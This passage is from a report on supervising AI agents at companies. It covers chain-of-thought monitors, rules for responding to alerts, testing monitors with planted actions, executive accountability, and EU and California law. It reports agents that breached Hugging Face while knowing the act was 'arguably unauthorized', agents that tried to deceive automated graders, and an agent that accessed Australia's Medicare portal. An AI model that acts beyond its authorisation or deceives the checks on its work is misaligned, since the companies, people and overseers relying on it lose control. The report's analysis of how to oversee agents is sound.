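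Monitoring each agent separately would also have missed much of what mattered. The agents shared discoveries and assigned one another work, so an agent's own record might not show where its instructions came from. None of the 22 tools that Telukunta and colleagues reviewed fully covered such interactions.

### Monitoring agents' reasoning

OpenAI now aims to use chain-of-thought monitoring wherever its models have access to tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, it already requires this monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. For models in its more powerful Astra class, it also requires monitoring in all other work with tools.

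The monitors look for signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security controls. An agent's reasoning can reveal its purpose before its actions do. During the attack, one agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A log of its actions alone would not have shown that it recognised the problem.

OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert:

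- It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying.
- The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders can stop the work.
- If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
- OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

On 27 June, the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false to keep it running. This default makes sense for a company whose agents can do serious damage in minutes, but it works only if serious alerts are rare. A responder who spent 30 minutes on each alert could handle at most 48 in a day. With 10,094 alerts, the invented company would either ignore the rule or keep its agents paused.

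The rule can also be too slow. If the notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, a harmful agent would have an hour to work. The invented company's sales agent could read 2,400 payroll records in that time.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the event, and had already used what it learned from the incident to make its investigation monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. The tests are therefore weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an attack nobody has studied. The false-alarm rate also matters, because a monitor that paged staff about every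 run would have caught this one too.

An agent's reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the monitor can read it and it reflects what the agent is doing. OpenAI reports that the models in this incident were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, but a different model might not be. A company that buys access to a model may not receive its full reasoning, and would then have to rely more on records of the agent's actions.

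### Testing monitors on live systems

Independent measurements of detection rates and times on companies' live systems would settle most of this dispute. An outside tester could plant actions that look harmful but can do no damage, as a company might do to test its reviewers. Some of these actions should come from test agents missing from the inventory, some should depend on several agents working together, and some should be ones the monitor's maker has never seen.

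Suppose a tester plants 100 such actions in the invented company's systems:

| Stage | Actions remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | |
| Made by agents the company monitors | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 72 | 8 |
| Stopped by staff or software in time | 45 | 27 |

The company stops 45% of the actions, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Its monitor flags 90% of what it checks, so a better one could flag at most eight more actions. Faster and better decisions about alerts could stop 27 more.

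For each action, the tester would need to record the time from the action to the alert and the time from the alert to the stop. An average would hide the worst delays, so the report should also give the slowest tenth of times. The tests should run at night and on weekends, and the tester should count the false alerts raised over the same period.

Companies may find such tests hard to arrange. In Pentera's survey, 30% of respondents named unclear testing methods as one of their two biggest barriers to securing AI. A shared set of planted actions would help and would make results comparable between companies, but testers would have to keep changing it, because vendors would soon tune their monitors to catch the old actions.

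## One accountable executive or shared accountability?

In the example above, 55 of 100 planted actions got past the invented company's monitors and staff. If those actions had been real, the board would have asked who was accountable. Some companies expect one executive, usually the CISO, to answer for any security failure. Critics want to share accountability among the executives whose teams build, run and pay for the systems involved.

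### The case for one executive

An executive who shares a loss with others has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a new check on the refund agent costs $30,000 and would prevent $80,000 in losses. An executive who thinks only about their own position will pay for it when:

```
cost of the check < their share of the loss × loss prevented
```

An executive who answers for the whole loss would buy the check, because it costs $30,000 and saves $80,000. If four departments split the loss equally, each would save only $20,000, so none would buy it alone. They could each contribute $7,500, but someone would have to propose that and persuade the others.

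Having a single accountable executive also makes it clear who must act when something goes wrong. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, warns that when an agent exceeds its scope, unclear ownership can delay decisions and make it harder to tell who should contain the damage. A commentary on liability in Infosecurity Magazine suggests that companies rehearse such an event and, if it takes them more than a minute to say who owns the response, fix that first.

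### The case for sharing accountability

In the same calculation, making a single executive accountable can fail if that executive doesn't control the budget. If the CISO is accountable for the whole $80,000 but customer service controls the refund agent's budget, the CISO would want to buy the check but couldn't authorize it.

Another commentary in Infosecurity Magazine argues that this position is common. One team may be responsible for the vulnerability, another may run the affected systems, and a third may handle the response. When attackers take over customer accounts, for example, engineers may make the repairs instead of the security team. The commentary argues that CISOs should still be accountable for decisions within their remit. But it says boards should also ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to address a known risk, and who accepted that risk if the company delayed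 the repair.

Suppose the CISO warns in March that the refund agent could pay customers twice. The head of customer service launches it anyway, and by June the agent has lost $80,000. If the CISO answers for every loss, the head of customer service benefits from an early launch at no personal risk. A signed record of who accepted the risk would make that person accountable for the loss.

Many CISOs see value in sharing accountability with other executives. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 62% said joint accountability was most valuable for key security initiatives, and 55% said so for security budgets. CISOs who shared accountability for the budget with non-technical executives were also more likely to say they could link spending to reduced risk (35% compared with 25%). The CISOs were assessing their own reporting, and Splunk did not compare how many incidents each group had.

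Shared accountability works badly if the other executives don't understand what they are signing. In the same survey, 85% of CISOs named other executives' weak knowledge of cybersecurity as an obstacle to working together. A head of sales who has never heard of prompt injection can formally accept the risk of it without having assessed that risk.

Deloitte proposes that each significant use of AI have one accountable owner, who is not the CISO by default. This avoids part of this dispute, because one person answers for each agent and is likely to control its budget. The proposal works less well for systems that agents share. If a flaw in the platform team's credential store lets 20 agents misbehave at once, 20 owners each answer for a small part of the damage. The company would also need to name someone to answer for the shared systems.

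### What the surveys asked

Both sides quote surveys, which seem to disagree about how often the CISO is in charge. They asked different people about different things.

In July and August 2025, Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in nine countries for Splunk, which sells security and monitoring software. 96% said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management, but they were describing their own jobs, and others at the same company may have had the same responsibility. Splunk reports that CISOs also sit on cross-departmental committees that review proposed uses of AI. Only 6% were using agentic AI in their security work at the time, so few had much experience supervising agents there.

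*The AI Speed Tax* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 IT decision-makers with influence over cybersecurity at large organisations. Sapio Research ran it in the last quarter of 2025 for Fastly, which sells services that deliver and protect websites. Of the respondents, 73% said the CISO was "ultimately responsible" when a breach occurred. The commentary in Infosecurity Magazine repeats this figure but changes "responsible" to "accountable". Fastly probably meant something close to "accountable", given the word "ultimately", but respondents could have been thinking of the person who leads the response. The question also covered all breaches, not only those involving AI agents.

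Baron's figures come from an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 650 CISOs | Their own responsibility for AI governance and risk | 96% responsible |
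| Fastly | 2,000 IT decision-makers | Who is ultimately responsible for a breach | CISO 73% |
| Baron, first question | 228 IT and security professionals | Who decides how agents log in and what they can access | Security 28%, engineering 21%, IT 19%, identity team 9%, no clear owner 9% |
| Baron, second question | The same 228 | Who is responsible when an agent does something unintended | Security or IT 28%, engineering 25%, business or product owner 18%, unsure 15%, shared 9%, the user who started it 6% |

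Every figure in the table could apply to the invented company, but an average of the surveys would not show how it divides responsibility. Its CISO writes the rules for agents, so the company counts towards Splunk's 96%. The CISO would probably lose their job after a serious breach, which fits Fastly's 73%. But the platform team issues the agents' credentials, and the head of customer service is accountable for a double refund.

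The same people answered both of Baron's questions, and their answers changed with the wording. Security and IT together made up 47% of the answers about who controls agents' access, but only 28% of the answers about who is responsible for an agent's mistake. Business owners and the users who start an agent's task appeared as answers only to the second question. Many companies therefore seem to give security or IT control over agents' access without holding them responsible for what the agents do with it.

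The finding that no department had a majority is much more certain than security's lead over engineering on the first question. With 228 respondents, a seven-percentage-point gap could be due to chance, even if the sample were random.

A small change in wording can also make a result look worse. Baron's report says 32% of organisations could "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's. The other 68% would include a company that can usually tell the difference, but the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), drops the word "very".

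In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations had agents using shared service accounts and 31% had agents working under an employee's identity, so those organisations' records may attribute an agent's actions to the wrong person.

### Ownership at companies that put AI first

Fastly also asked whether it was clear who was responsible for incidents. 43% said it was, and 43% said it was not. The answers differed sharply between companies that called themselves "AI-first", about three-quarters of the sample, and the rest:

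| | AI-first companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Say the CISO is ultimately responsible for breaches | 79% | 57% |
| Say it is unclear who handles incident response | 51% | 23% |
| Average time to recover from an incident | 6.8 months | 3.9 months |
| Average cost of incidents, as a share of annual revenue | 3.13% | 1.33% |

AI-first companies were more likely to name the CISO as accountable, and also more likely to be unclear about who did the work. Holding one person accountable evidently doesn't settle who should act. If the two percentages, 79% and 51%, cover the same respondents, at least 30% of AI-first companies must have given both answers, because the percentages add up to 130%.

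These figures can't show that unclear ownership slows recovery, because Fastly compared companies by how they use AI and did not publish recovery times by who owned the response. Recovery times may differ because AI-first companies have more complicated systems or because they notice and report incidents sooner. The figures also don't show that making the CISO responsible causes harm.

### Who can act, and how fast

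Supporters of a single executive say that one person can decide faster than a group. That depends on whether the group has to agree. Suppose there is an 80% chance of reaching any given executive within 15 minutes at night:

```
one named executive:             0.80        = 80%
three executives, all must agree: 0.80³      = 51%
three executives, any can act:   1 − 0.20³   = 99%
```

Requiring three executives to approve stopping an AI agent is slower than relying on the CISO alone. Letting any one of the three stop it is more reliable than either arrangement, assuming that the executives are unavailable independently of one another, which would not be true during a company event they all attend. A company can give several people the authority to stop an agent and still hold one person accountable for the outcome.

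Whoever has the authority to stop an agent also needs a way to do it. In Baron's survey, only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 7% had no clear way to do so. Naming an accountable executive would not help those companies stop an agent any sooner.

A company can take longer to tell outsiders about an incident than to stop it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later and at least 72 days after the access itself.

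A named executive with a duty to report might have shortened the second delay. But that executive could not have reported the access before hearing about it, and at least a month passed between the access and August. The dates also don't show why the report took as long as it did. The company may have been unsure who should make it, or it may have been checking what the agent had done. To determine which, an investigator would need to know who learned of the access first, whom they told, and who had the authority to contact the government.

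### Personal liability

A CISO may be personally liable as well as accountable to an employer. In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. The question covered incidents in general, so the increase can't be attributed to AI agents. The survey also doesn't show how often CISOs are sued.

Companies have responded, though not always in ways that reduce the risk. Fastly found that 94% of the organisations it surveyed had changed their policies because of CISOs' growing accountability. 45% offered security staff more legal support, 42% promised closer scrutiny of what they disclose about security, and 44% gave the CISO a part in strategic decisions. The last figure is little changed from Fastly's previous survey, in which 41% had increased the CISO's part in such decisions at board level. Marshall Erwin, Fastly's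 CISO, described the defensive measures as "little more than self-preservation".

The two commentaries in Infosecurity Magazine disagree about how useful paperwork is. The one on shared accountability says that legal support and disclosure procedures "do not patch systems". The one on liability argues, in effect, that documents are often part of security because they let a company show that it took reasonable care. It recommends preparing written decision rights, tested escalation routes and a record of who owns what before an incident. It also advises CISOs to check whether the company's directors' and officers' insurance covers incidents caused by agents, since some policies exclude known risks.

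Some accountability documents protect only the CISO, while others also protect the people whose data is at risk. A decision-rights map, which records who may make which decisions, protects 2,600 employees' pay records as well as the CISO if it lets an analyst pause a sales forecasting agent at 2:10 a.m. A memo recording that the CISO once raised concerns about service accounts protects only the CISO, unless someone then limits the accounts.

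Fear of liability could also make a CISO too cautious. If the CISO answers for every loss an agent causes but gets no credit for the work it saves, the CISO's safest choice is to refuse every request for an agent. That would encourage people to use the unregistered agents that Englman warns about. An owner who answers for both the agent's losses and its benefits has a better reason to weigh them fairly.

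### What EU and California law require

The EU's AI Act contains rules on who must oversee an AI system, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers how the maker of such a system must design it for human oversight. Article 26 covers the "deployer", the company that uses it. In the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer's duties include the following:

- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
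- It must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to believe it presents a risk as the Act defines it.
- It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

The article places the duties on the company, which may organise its own resources to carry them out, and does not mention a CISO or any other executive. A company could therefore comply by making one executive accountable or by sharing accountability. But it can't meet the rule by naming a senior person and leaving the oversight to staff who have no authority.

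Suppose the invented company uses an agent to rank job applicants. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts such a system with a chatbot that answers employees' general questions, and warns that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. If a recruiter notices that the agent ranks every applicant over 50 last, the recruiter needs the power to suspend it or a quick route to someone who has that power. The CISO may be a poor choice for this role, because the rankings wouldn't look like a security problem. IAPP also reports that companies often assume an organisation chart is enough to prove human oversight, but a chart doesn't show whether the recruiter has been trained or can stop the agent.

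Companies now have longer to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which were postponed by an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. For products covered by Annex I, they are delayed by 12 months to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards and national arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

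The amendment also relaxed the general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter rule remains for high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended Article 26, which still requires oversight by people with the necessary competence.

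According to Fastly, another EU law, the 2022 NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, allows executives to be temporarily suspended if they are judged incapable of meeting their cybersecurity responsibilities, and allows damages against general managers and chief executives. This is a reason not to treat the CISO as the only person who could face penalties.

Since January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to use an AI system's autonomous operation as a legal defense, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which relies on an analysis by The Lyon Firm, a law firm. If the refund agent wrongly took money from a customer, the company could not defend itself merely by saying that the agent had made the decision. As described, the rule doesn't determine which of the company's executives should answer for the loss.

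According to the same commentary, no court has yet decided a major lawsuit over whether executives are liable for an autonomous agent's actions, but such cases will probably depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Any advice about how a CISO can avoid personal liability for an agent is therefore partly a guess.

### Comparing incidents under different owners

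To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare what happened in real incidents at companies with different arrangements. They should record who had the power to act as well as who was accountable, because the strongest objection to a single executive is that the CISO often lacks that power. That gives four groups:

| | Accountable people can act | Accountable people can't act |
|---|---|---|
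| **One executive** | The CISO can suspend any agent and pay for repairs | The CISO answers for every agent but has to ask other departments for changes |
| **Shared** | Each executive controls the agents they answer for | A committee answers for the agents, and no member can stop one alone |

If companies in the left-hand column did better regardless of how many accountable executives they had, authority would matter more than how many there are. If companies with one accountable executive did better in both columns, the case for a single executive would be much stronger.

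The researchers could measure the time from the first alert to stopping the agent, the time from learning of an incident to reporting it, the money lost, and whether a similar incident followed. Fastly found that 66% of organisations had a repeat incident within three months. If the rate were 66% in one group and 56% in another, a study would need about 370 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups of that size would take about 1,500 companies, fewer than Fastly surveyed.

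Fastly asked the same organisations who was ultimately responsible, whether ownership was clear and how long recovery took. It could use those answers to publish recovery times by ownership, separately for AI-first companies and the rest, which would remove one of the main problems with its current comparison.

Those answers would still be weakened by hindsight, because respondents gave them after the incidents. A company that recovered slowly may conclude that nobody was in charge, and one that suffered a serious breach may appoint a single executive in response. A better study would record each company's arrangements before any incidents. It should ask for evidence, such as the name of the person who could stop a particular agent that night, since executives may describe the arrangements they intended to have.

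The EU's postponed rules could supply some of this evidence. From December 2027, companies that use AI for the purposes listed in Annex III will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. If those reports recorded who was authorized to suspend the system and how long that person took to do it, researchers could compare companies without relying on a vendor's survey.
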